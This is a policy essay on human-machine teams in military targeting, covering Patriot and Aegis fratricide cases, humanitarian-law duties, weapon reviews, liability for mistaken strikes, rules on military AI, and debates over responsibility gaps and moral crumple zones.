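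In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews needed automatic mode because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step. According to Hawley, the Army became overconfident in the system after the war, cut crew training and staffed Patriot with less experienced people. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of automated air defence and unsuccessfully argued for caution. By 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

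| | Army: Patriot | Navy: Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Favoured the system's decisions | Favoured decisions by people |
| Default setting | Automatic engagement | People could identify tracks by hand even in automatic modes |
| Crew | Less experienced after 1991 | Several qualified officers and sailors worked on identification |
| Training | Rote drills, with little practice in judgement | Warned that identification equipment could fail |

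During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Kahn and colleagues also count a third friendly-fire incident, in which a Patriot battery was mistaken for an enemy missile system. The crew that hit the Tornado believed they were defending themselves, because the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars.

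The second shootdown resulted from an attempt to prevent another mistake. Commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that people could review each launch and veto it. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But because the system was in automatic mode, the order caused the first available launcher to fire. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor found the F-18 and shot it down.

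Changing the default setting would not have been enough. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a misidentified track. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever the setting. He had an interest in showing his warnings were right, but a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also found fault with Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software.

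After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. The Army added checks before launch and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but it did not substantially lengthen training. Colonel Tony Behrens, a career Army air-defence officer, writes that the services still struggle to make their systems, doctrine and organisations work together. He wants them to merge their air-defence "cultures".

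The Navy's approach also failed in 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. They were fighting Iranian ships, had intelligence warning of an attack that weekend, and knew that an Iraqi jet had hit the USS Stark a year earlier. They seem to have trusted their expectations over the display.

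The comparison does not show which service had the safer approach, because it includes no error rates and the two systems are less alike than their lists of functions suggest. Aegis crews can switch on several automatic functions separately, while Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing. Ballistic missiles also leave less time for human judgement than aircraft do. The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, so it may not reflect what the Vincennes crew had learned. But the Army went from advising against Patriot's automatic mode to making it the default, which shows that an organisation can change who effectively decides without changing the machine.

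### The people between developers and users

A crew or government that uses an AI system needs someone to explain what the system can and cannot do. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, study this role in decisions about whether to go to war. An integrator is a person or group that connects an AI system's developers with its military or political users. Integrators may be project managers, engineers, lawyers or specialists in how people work with equipment.

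Software might interpret a neighbouring country's troop movements as preparation for an invasion while a cabinet is considering whether to strike first. The developers may know that the model learned mostly from another country's exercises, but not that the neighbour holds a large parade every spring. The ministers may know about the parade, but not that the training data matter. Neither group knows enough to ask the other the right question, so the integrator has to understand both.

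The groups also differ in their norms. Some people regard mathematics and AI as neutral, while others think they depend on the culture and context in which people use them. Users often want simple tools. When the US military tried a planning aid in 2003, users kept asking for one easy way to enter information, though the tool offered a richer, more complicated one. An integrator who simplifies the tool for them may remove details that the developers consider essential.

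Integrators usually have less power than the people they advise. A minister or general can overrule them, or dismiss them if they are outside consultants. Müller and colleagues fear that this leads to "employee silence", in which integrators keep their doubts to themselves. Integrators also have few chances to test a system on its real users, because only a few people hold these offices at a time and the officeholders change.

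Decisions to start a war make all this harder because each one typically involves a new enemy, and a model has few earlier decisions to learn from. Failure is also difficult to recognise. If an enemy breaks a code and acts on a message, the sender may find out. But if a government strikes first because software predicted an invasion, nobody can learn whether the invasion would have happened, so the integrator may never get evidence that the system was wrong.

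Müller and colleagues use a case from 2025 to show what can happen without integrators. Senior US officials discussed an imminent operation in Yemen on the messaging app Signal. One official's phone had saved a journalist's number under the wrong name, and the journalist ended up in the group. The encryption worked, and the failure lay in how the officials used the app. Müller and colleagues are confident that trained integrators would have caught the problem. Integrators might have caught it, but the paper's own argument about power implies that the officials could have ignored them. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often integrators stay silent or whether involving them improves decisions.

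### Groupthink and the appeal of numbers

Groupthink is the tendency of a close-knit group to protect its agreement by discouraging doubt. AI could strengthen it by appearing to confirm what the group already believes. For example, analysts who expect an attack might fill an archive with reports that fit that expectation. If a model trained on the archive then predicts an attack, officials may take this as independent evidence, and anyone who disagrees has to dispute the prediction as well as their colleagues' view.

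The problem of unheard doubts is much older than AI. The 2004 Butler Review of British intelligence on Iraq's weapons found that key judgements did not properly reflect how limited the underlying intelligence was. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, examine whether AI might make such failures more likely. They did the study at the Alan Turing Institute for the UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. They interviewed or held focus groups with 30 people, mostly analysts and officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials had to respond to a threat to an election using invented results from an AI system.

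Hughes and colleagues warn that a system trained on past intelligence may repeat old assessments, and that analysts who think it infallible may stop challenging it. But the officials in the exercise scrutinised the machine's results much more than they would other intelligence, and wanted confirmation from sources they could interpret. More worryingly, officials with technical expertise led the discussion, which left the others out of parts of it. One participant admitted to knowing too little about AI to feel able to decide.

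Silence of this kind can contribute to groupthink, but the study did not measure groupthink. AI might even reduce it. Some interviewees suggested using AI to argue against an assessment, which could help a junior analyst who is reluctant to contradict a superior but would do little if the leader has already stopped listening.

Numbers can also draw attention away from other evidence. The study reports that decision-makers value comparisons, quantities and trends, which AI can supply in large amounts. A system could show that the number of vehicles near a border has risen by 40% in a week. A diplomat's impression that the opposing general wants to avoid a war is harder to quantify, even if it matters more. The officials in the exercise sensibly trusted AI more to identify events than to explain their causes. One interviewee also warned that detailed information about an AI tool could lead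 decision-makers to give the tool too much weight and discard other sources.

### How uncertainty gets lost before it reaches a minister

Intelligence analysts cannot pass on everything they know about a model to a minister with ten minutes to read. Hughes and colleagues recommend simplifying the technical uncertainty at each stage, which they call "dimensionality reduction":

1. The analyst starts with several measures of the model, such as its error rates, along with where its training data came from.
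2. The analyst reduces these to two, the model's accuracy and its consistency in the past.
3. The analyst combines the two into one "statistical confidence" rating.
4. The rating, together with other intelligence, helps the analyst choose the standard phrases for probability and confidence that the minister will read.

The study does not describe this as a loss, but the rating can hide which kind of mistake a system makes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 social media accounts belong to a foreign state. System A flags 50 of them and no innocent accounts. System B flags all 100, plus 50 innocent accounts. Both make 50 mistakes, so both are 95% accurate. If they have also been equally consistent, they will get the same rating.

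The two systems differ in ways that matter to the minister, but this information is lost by the second step. A flags only foreign accounts but misses half of them. B catches every foreign account, but a third of the accounts it flags are false alarms. A minister who wants to expose the foreign accounts publicly needs to know about B's false alarms, while one who wants to announce that the threat is over needs to know about the accounts A missed.

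Hughes and colleagues hold the analyst responsible for taking a model's limits into account in the written judgement, and they want technical details to be available on request. But a minister who is told only that confidence is high has little reason to ask for them. In the exercise, only a minority of officials asked for further technical detail.

Sending ministers every measure of a system's performance would probably not work. The UK's Covid-19 inquiry heard that Boris Johnson, as prime minister, struggled with key terms, statistics and graphs. A sentence stating whether the system tends to miss real cases or raise false alarms would be more useful to a minister like him than a table of error rates.

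The study shows where uncertainty could be lost, but it did not trace real assessments to see how much of that uncertainty reached ministers. No ministers took part in the exercise, and the officials knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful than usual.

### Organisational culture and national culture

Most of this evidence concerns organisations. Patriot and Aegis are especially useful cases because national culture cannot easily explain why the US Army and US Navy ran them differently. The Army also changed its approach to Patriot within twenty years, much faster than national culture is likely to change.

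Claims about national culture have far less support. The Australian Defence Force's plans for future command state that mission command "utilises Australian culture to generate an advantage", and Neads and colleagues connect officers' attitudes to "mateship" and the legend of the Australian soldier in the First World War. These ideas may well influence how officers talk about machines. But Neads and colleagues interviewed no comparison group from another country, so their study cannot show that Australians would use the same software differently from anyone else.

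Some of its own examples suggest similarities between countries instead of differences. British and Australian officers abandoned digital maps that they could not rely on, and complaints that generals use digital links to interfere come from Australia, Britain and the United States. The nine-country aircraft experiment compared people from different countries, but they were members of the public working alone, without a commander, doctrine or military training. A proper test would give similar units from several armies the same software, orders and training, and compare how often they corrected the software's mistakes.

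## What the law requires of people in the team

Units use the same software in different ways, but they must all meet the same legal standard. International humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict, places duties on people and states and has no special category for a machine that shares in a decision. An officer has the same duties whether a target comes from an analyst, an informer or software.

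Most of those duties appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Britain, Australia and most of their allies have joined it. The United States has not, but it accepts much of the content as customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty.

### What an attacker has to know

*Distinction* means attacking only combatants and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The officer therefore has to know what people are using the building for now and what the enemy would lose if it were destroyed. The label "ammunition depot, 87%" helps the officer judge how the building is used, but not what advantage destroying it would bring.

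If there is doubt about whether a normally civilian building is serving a military purpose, the attacker must presume that it is not. No treaty defines this doubt as a percentage. Even if the score is perfectly accurate, about 13 of every 100 buildings with that score are not depots, and an officer who can see flour sacks has more reason for doubt than that average suggests. A civilian building near a military target, such as the school beside a naval base that was struck in Minab, Iran, in 2026, keeps its protection unless it has become a military objective itself.

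*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Software can help a commander estimate the harm, for instance by showing that four people are usually near the building at midnight and thirty at breakfast. The advantage depends on the plan. Destroying a depot is worth much more if the enemy will attack tomorrow than if it is already withdrawing. A language model with access to the plan might estimate this too, perhaps quite well. But the law gives no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, so a person still has to judge what is excessive and be accountable for that judgment.

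The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia gave courts a way to assess that judgement in its 2003 decision against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić. It asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. If that information included a machine's recommendation, a court would have to decide whether relying on it was reasonable. The answer would depend heavily on what the commander knew about the machine's mistakes.

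Human-machine teams put the most strain on the duty to take *precautions in attack*. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. They must also choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. They can't verify a target by relying on the machine's recommendation alone, or by checking its label against the outdated register that produced it. When Britain joined the protocol, it declared that commanders have to decide on information from all sources reasonably available at the time, so an officer who could have opened the video would struggle to defend relying on the label alone.

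What is feasible depends on the time available, which the attacker sometimes chooses. A crew with a missile coming towards it has only seconds. But a headquarters that decides to clear 5,000 targets a day has created its own time pressure, so its claim that nobody could have checked more carefully is much weaker, though courts have not settled how much. Software can also raise the standard. If a program can compare every target with a current list of schools and hospitals in a second, a staff with that program has little excuse for not running it.

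### Reviewing software that changes or only advises

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States conducts similar reviews under its own policy. For a bomb, lawyers and engineers look at test results on where it lands and what it does, check whether any treaty bans it, and approve it for particular uses. The review remains useful for years because later bombs of the same design behave much like the ones tested.

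Software can change after the legal review. Suppose lawyers approve a target classifier in March, when it is right 90% of the time. In June the supplier retrains it and its accuracy rises to 93%, but it now mistakes bakeries with night deliveries for depots. The update improves the usual measure of performance but adds an error that matters legally, because bakeries are civilian buildings. A state could require a new review after every significant change, but someone would first have to test each update to find out whether the change is significant.

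US counter-drone policy has to deal with this problem while also speeding up reviews. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in September 2026. Under the memo, the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, and lawyers should finish weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Vincent's (2026) *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* reports that Hegseth reissued the memo in November. Ten days may be plenty to review a net that catches drones, but for software that learns, just deciding whether a change is material could take most of the work of a full review.

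Article 36 fits software that only gives advice even less well. The article covers means and methods of warfare as well as weapons, so there is a good argument that it includes software that helps determine what an army strikes. But a state could reply that the software harms nobody and that the bomb has already passed its own review. The counter-drone memo exempts systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, from extensive legal review. That is sensible for a microphone that detects the sound of propellers, but the same reasoning would also exempt software that produces a target list.

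A review of the software alone would also not cover how people use it. The target list may be safe enough if an officer has twenty minutes and a second source for each entry, but dangerous if the officer has only seventeen seconds. A review of Patriot in 1984 would not have covered the way the US Army was using it by 2003. A better review would cover the whole method, including staffing and pace, and would lapse if either changed much.

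### Who is liable for a mistaken strike

Suppose the software labels a bakery as an ammunition depot because of an outdated register. The officer approves the strike after fifteen seconds, and twelve people die. The colonel had set a daily quota of approvals. The supplier knew from its own tests that the model confused food warehouses with depots. It had told the procurement office, but the office did not pass the warning on to anyone.

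**The officer.** The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. The court generally requires intent and knowledge, and a mistake of fact is a defence if it means that the accused lacked them. The officer meant to hit a depot, so there was probably no war crime. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient in Galić's case, so an officer who suspected that the target was civilian and went ahead anyway could have been guilty there, but might well escape conviction under the Rome Statute. Automation bias makes even recklessness difficult to prove, because an officer who trusts the label may never suspect that it is wrong.

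National military law can punish carelessness, though usually less severely than deliberate crimes. In 2015 a US aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges, because its investigators concluded that the crew did not know the building was a hospital.

**The colonel.** A commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This responsibility depends on a subordinate having committed a crime, so the colonel does not bear it if the officer committed none. The software cannot commit a crime because it is not a person. The colonel could still face discipline for the quota, which arguably breached the duty to take precautions.

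The supplier knew about the fault but did not control the strike. In the United States, it would also have strong protection from lawsuits. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of some of the dead sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) because the deaths arose from combat.

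Recent US policy gives suppliers less control. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that in January Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Soldiers have good reason to want this, but a supplier that discovered the bakery fault after delivery would need permission to correct it, even though its staff understood the fault.

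**The state.** The conduct of armed forces counts as the conduct of their state, and a claimant does not generally have to prove that any particular person had a guilty mind. How the team divided its knowledge therefore matters much less. The claimant still has to show a breach, such as a failure to do everything feasible to verify the target. The state holds the logs that would contain the evidence, and victims usually cannot sue a foreign state in their own courts. Iran took the airliner case to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the victims' families without accepting liability.

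### A chain of responsibility

Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022), in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, argue that liability should depend on how the person and the machine interacted. Communication in a team goes both ways, so each member can distort what the other perceives. They give three hypothetical cases:

- A pilot attacks a convoy because sensor drones have assessed it as military. It is full of refugees.
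- A destroyer's automated defences correctly assess an approaching aircraft as harmless. The captain disagrees and shoots down an allied fighter.
- The enemy hacks an armed robot on patrol. It gives false warnings, and the soldier teamed with it kills a comrade.

A human was in the loop in each case. Walker-Munro and Assaad compare the cases using three conditions for blame: knowing the relevant facts, having a suitable alternative, and being free to choose it. The captain is probably most to blame, since the correct assessment was available and holding fire may have been possible. The soldier had false information and almost no time. The pilot is in between, because much depends on whether the pilot could have looked at the convoy first.

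The officer who approved the bakery did not know the facts. The officer could have opened the video, but doing so would have made it harder to meet the colonel's quota. Walker-Munro and Assaad also ask whether a person is really deciding when the machine has presented the situation so that only one option looks reasonable. A list that shows the depot label but leaves out the bakery's trading records would come close to that.

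One proposal borrows the "chain of responsibility" from Australian road freight law. Under that law, everyone who handles a shipment must make their part of the work as safe as is reasonably practicable, and investigators examine the whole chain after an accident. For a military team, the chain would run from design to deployment abroad. Designers would get legal and ethical advice, and testers would attach mandatory warnings about hazards they could not remove. The armed forces would run their own tests under realistic conditions and keep untrained people off the system.

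This suits the bakery case well. Investigators could ask whether the supplier's warning was adequate, why the procurement office did nothing with it, and whether the colonel could have set a slower pace, without having to decide whether the officer or the software "really" chose the target. One person's failure would not excuse another's, because shares of responsibility do not have to add up to 100%.

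The proposal has large gaps, however. Freight law works because a regulator can prosecute a haulage company, but a defence ministry is unlikely to welcome prosecution over a strike abroad. Walker-Munro and Assaad acknowledge that secrecy and opaque software would still obstruct investigators. They also note the "state of the art" defence, which protects a manufacturer if practicable testing could not have found the defect. That could excuse many defects in foundation models. Their scheme also requires that a person can intervene at any time, which brings back the weaknesses of supervision.

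Many governments think existing law already covers the people who deploy these systems. In 2019 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, agreed that people cannot transfer accountability to machines. On this view, the officer and the colonel had a duty to take precautions, and using software they did not understand was one way to breach it. The state is responsible for both of them.

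This seems right about who has the duties, but it is less convincing about punishment, because an honest mistake is usually not a war crime, even if it is careless. AI did not create this gap between duty and punishment, which already existed at Kunduz and aboard the Vincennes. But AI may increase the number of deaths from such mistakes by producing many more targets with a plausible reason attached to each. Whether somebody is morally to blame for those deaths is a separate question.

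### The rules on military AI

General humanitarian law covers any attack, including one that starts with a software recommendation. The rules written for autonomy and AI have more gaps, and several leave out decision-support systems like the target list.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Defense Department staff | Mostly not, unless it is part of a weapon |
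| US responsible-AI tenets | Nobody strictly | Yes |
| UK JSP 936 | Ministry of Defence staff | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Companies and public bodies | Not if the use is exclusively military |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | No |
| UN resolution on military AI (2024) | Nobody | Yes |

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and it listed failures of human-machine interaction among the causes of unintended attacks. Lawfare reported that the 2023 update clarified the policy more than it changed it. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, including functions that cue targets to an operator, but a separate program that sends a list of targets to a headquarters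 seems to fall outside it.

Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang points out that the phrase has never had a clear definition. Tan (2026) makes a similar complaint about the term "autonomous weapons" in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered a new version within 90 days and annual reviews after that. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concerns about a revision that would shorten testing or curtail human judgement. The deadline passed in early September, and the department does not appear to have published a new text. The memorandum makes commanders accountable for how their organisations use AI, but that clause concerns Americans' privacy and civil liberties, so it would not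 apply to the bakery case.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revision of the Pentagon's targeting guidance, approved in April 2026, envisions AI initiating actions while people monitor it. The revised guidance acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI raises serious legal dilemmas and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

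The department also has six tenets of responsible AI, from a 2021 memo, which apply to decision aids as well as weapons. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a US Government Accountability Office survey of officials on 10 AI projects, some of them for identifying targets or improving tactical decisions. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample is small, with 10 projects out of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. But a force needs monitoring after deployment to notice if an update makes a system mislabel civilian buildings such as bakeries.

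Congress may replace some of this with law. According to Liang, a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write the directive's review process into statute. Covered systems would have to let operators intervene and would have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and the department would have to log failures and near misses. The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put strong safeguards in the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The records would probably help investigators most, since they could show whether the officer's "second source" was the same old register.

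**Britain.** The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is an internal directive that all ministry staff must apply. It expressly covers decision-support tools, such as software that drafts courses of action, and image-recognition software used in surveillance. When AI advises an operator, staff should identify other sources of information and their origins, to understand how much the AI may influence the decision. In the bakery case, this could have exposed the shared register before anyone relied on it. But if a project cannot meet a requirement, staff may tailor it after assessing the risk. The directive also gives outsiders no obvious way to enforce it.

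**European Union.** The EU AI Act is binding and carries large fines, but it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, international law is a better framework for lethal force. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, not on who buys or supplies it. A company that sells the same model to hospitals and armies must still comply for the hospitals. The Act also applies if police borrow an army's software for ordinary law enforcement.

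In November 2026, members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years working on an international pact on lethal autonomous weapons. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries backed the agreement, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate is to "develop" a pact, which may or may not be binding.

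Those talks concern weapons. A broader General Assembly resolution of December 2024 affirmed that international law applies to AI throughout the military domain, including decision support, but such resolutions are not binding. So even if the Geneva talks succeed completely, the target list could still be governed only by general humanitarian law and each country's own rules.

### How unclear rules change what officers do

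Officers who are unsure what the law will count as reasonable have more reason to approve targets defensively, because they may have to explain in court why they overrode the machine, as some of the Australian officers feared. Better records could make this worse if investigators looked only at cases where an officer overrode the machine.

Administrative rules can create the same pressure. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* carries the Pentagon's announcement of the counter-drone memo. Anyone who denies a request to use a counter-drone system must document the reasons and send them to a central task force, and the announcement mentions no matching requirement for approvals. The memo does not authorise anyone to break the law, and slow approvals can lead to deaths. Still, the extra paperwork for denials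 could encourage a busy official to approve requests.

Other officers may refuse to use the software at all because they fear that relying on it would count as negligence. Refusing may protect them better than it protects civilians, because the software might have noticed the aid convoy on the road. There is little direct evidence on how often legal doubt leads to either approval or refusal. An experiment could test this by giving similar officers the same targets but different rules on who must explain a mistake.

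Working with allies who have different rules complicates this further. Suppose an American headquarters sends a British squadron a target that its software has found. The British staff must verify the target under the protocol and look for other sources under their own directive. They ask what the software based the identification on, but the Americans cannot tell them because that information is secret. The British can delay while they find their own evidence, decline the target, or trust that the Americans have checked it. But the Americans may assume that the British will check it before dropping the bomb.

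## Who is morally responsible, and whether a machine can be a teammate

If the American and British staffs each assume that the other has checked the building, and it turns out to be a bakery, most people would blame both, even if neither had committed a crime. But someone who could not have known the facts, or could not have acted differently, has a moral excuse, and AI might give everyone involved such an excuse.

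### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) illustrates the problem with a Mars rover. In the first case, a technician on Earth steers it by radio, but signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody blames the technician, who had too little control, and society bears the loss. Matthias then imagines a rover that steers itself and learns. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, rates how difficult each stretch was, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. It still falls into a hole. No command from the operator caused this, and the programmer can reply that the program was sensible and that the rover acted on experience it gathered on Mars.

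The argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to blame a person for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, so its makers and operators cannot predict everything it will do.
3. They therefore lack enough control over some of what it does.
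4. The machine cannot bear the blame either.
5. So such machines will cause some harms for which it is not fair to blame anyone.

Matthias leaves the fourth step largely implicit, but Sparrow (2007) argues for it in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because guarding them would be too great a burden. The programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets. Blaming the programmers for its choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander sent the aircraft into action but did not choose its target. Punishing the aircraft would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling, and Sparrow doubts that any machine ever will. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their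 commanders to control them but are not mature enough to be blamed.

Matthias thinks that giving up learning machines is unrealistic, so morality and law will have to adapt. Sparrow adds the premise that fighting a war is just only if someone can answer for the deaths it causes, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons. In his view, an army that ignores this requirement treats its enemies "like vermin". He accepts that accidents happen, but he objects to a type of weapon that typically leaves nobody to blame. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes a similar argument from human dignity, which holds that decisions affecting people's fundamental rights must come from accountable human deliberation.

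An officer approves each strike on the target list, but Sparrow thinks a version of the problem remains whenever people rely heavily on a machine's earlier decisions. His example is a fighter pilot whose display marks other aircraft as friend or foe. If the marking is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is to blame for believing it. An officer approving a target labelled "ammunition depot, 87%" is in much the same position.

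The weakest step is probably the third, from unpredictability to lack of control. Matthias dismisses statistics about a machine's failures because they do not guarantee that it will work on a given occasion. But suppose the officer knows that about 13 of every 100 labels with that score are false, and approves a false one without looking at the video. The officer did not know this label was false but knew the risk, and people often blame each other for taking unreasonable risks.

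### Who could answer for the harm

One proposed way to close the responsibility gap is to hold whoever chooses to use a machine responsible for the results. Gunners likewise know that some shells will land off target, and the officer who orders them to fire accepts responsibility for that. Sparrow objects that this treats smart weapons as if they were dumb ones. If a weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander would be taking the blame for choices the commander did not make.

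However, he concedes that the comparison with artillery may be close enough if "autonomous" means only that a weapon is somewhat unpredictable. This concession may apply to the target list, because software that ranks buildings arguably has no more autonomy than that. In *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, Vincent Müller goes further, arguing that even lethal autonomous weapons do not take responsibility away from people. He thinks they make it easier to hold people accountable for war crimes.

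Responsibility also depends on who made the choice and what they knew. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that senior commanders may deploy a system with only a rough idea of what it and their units can do. Leaders within a unit may know which of their people understand the system. So a general might be to blame for adopting software that nobody had tested properly, and a colonel for giving it to an untrained crew. The officer operating the software may have made neither decision.

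**Shared responsibility.** *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of people who work with swarms of robots, describes how AI spreads agency across design, data, training, testing and use. Responsibility could be shared in the same way, as in the proposal modelled on Australian freight law. This works well for the bakery strike described earlier, where several people were at fault. But if everyone took reasonable care, nobody deserves blame, so there is none to share.

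A group can also have a responsibility gap without any machine. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) defines a gap as a case in which no participant is "counterfactually" responsible, roughly meaning that no one could have prevented the outcome alone. If three officers decide by majority and all vote to strike the bakery, no officer could have changed the result by voting "no". Giving one of them a veto would close the gap under this definition, but it would not ensure that the officer knew enough to use it.

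A driver who is too drunk to brake is still responsible for the crash, because they chose to drink before driving. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) applies this reasoning to machines. Pilots sometimes need to override the systems that steer airliners away from collisions, so before relying on such a system, a pilot should check that it will allow them to do their duty. If the pilot neglects this and later cannot override the system, they are to blame for not checking. If they had no fair way to discover the problem, the blame may lie with the designers, who have a duty to make such checks possible.

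Before a shift, the officer could likewise ask what the software gets wrong and whether there will be time to open the videos. An officer who learns that there won't be time and says nothing shares the blame for what follows. But soldiers cannot easily turn down a post, so this duty should fall more heavily on the people who design the job.

Even if everyone does their duty, some people will die by mistake. Those deaths are closer to the loss of the first rover, and Sparrow allows for accidents in war. Much of the disagreement is then about how often a given system would leave nobody to blame, which depends on the system and how an army uses it.

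*Crisis Governance at the Joints* also distinguishes several kinds of gap. In a *culpability gap*, nobody deserves blame for the harm. In a *moral accountability gap*, nobody can explain why the decision was made, which can happen even if somebody is clearly to blame for using the software. In an *active responsibility gap*, nobody is aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent the harm. Duties accepted in advance address this last gap most directly.

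### The moral crumple zone

Conversely, Elish (2019) worries in *Moral Crumple Zones* that somebody will get the blame whether or not they deserve it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest operator absorbs the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the technology.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The operators had to infer a key water level from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room was badly designed, and managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

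In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots raised the nose, which made the aircraft stall. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The crash killed all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

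Elish also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so when a failure comes from the interaction between the pilot and the autopilot, only the pilot is left to blame.

The operators and pilots did make serious mistakes, but Elish argues that public accounts paid too little attention to everyone else. Public accounts don't focus on the operator after every accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame fell on its manufacturer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the accidents became public. Crumple zones are probably more likely when an accident is public at once and the operator appears to have had a chance to stop it, but we can't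 tell from a few famous accidents how common they are.

People might also take too much blame on themselves. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) proposes that people feel more responsible for a harmful mistake when their teammate is an AI system than when it is another person, because they see the AI as bound by its instructions and themselves as the one with real discretion. This is compatible with the experiment in which Belgian cadets and officers felt slightly less responsible with AI advice, because that experiment compared AI advice with no advice, not with advice from a person.

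### How one strike can produce both

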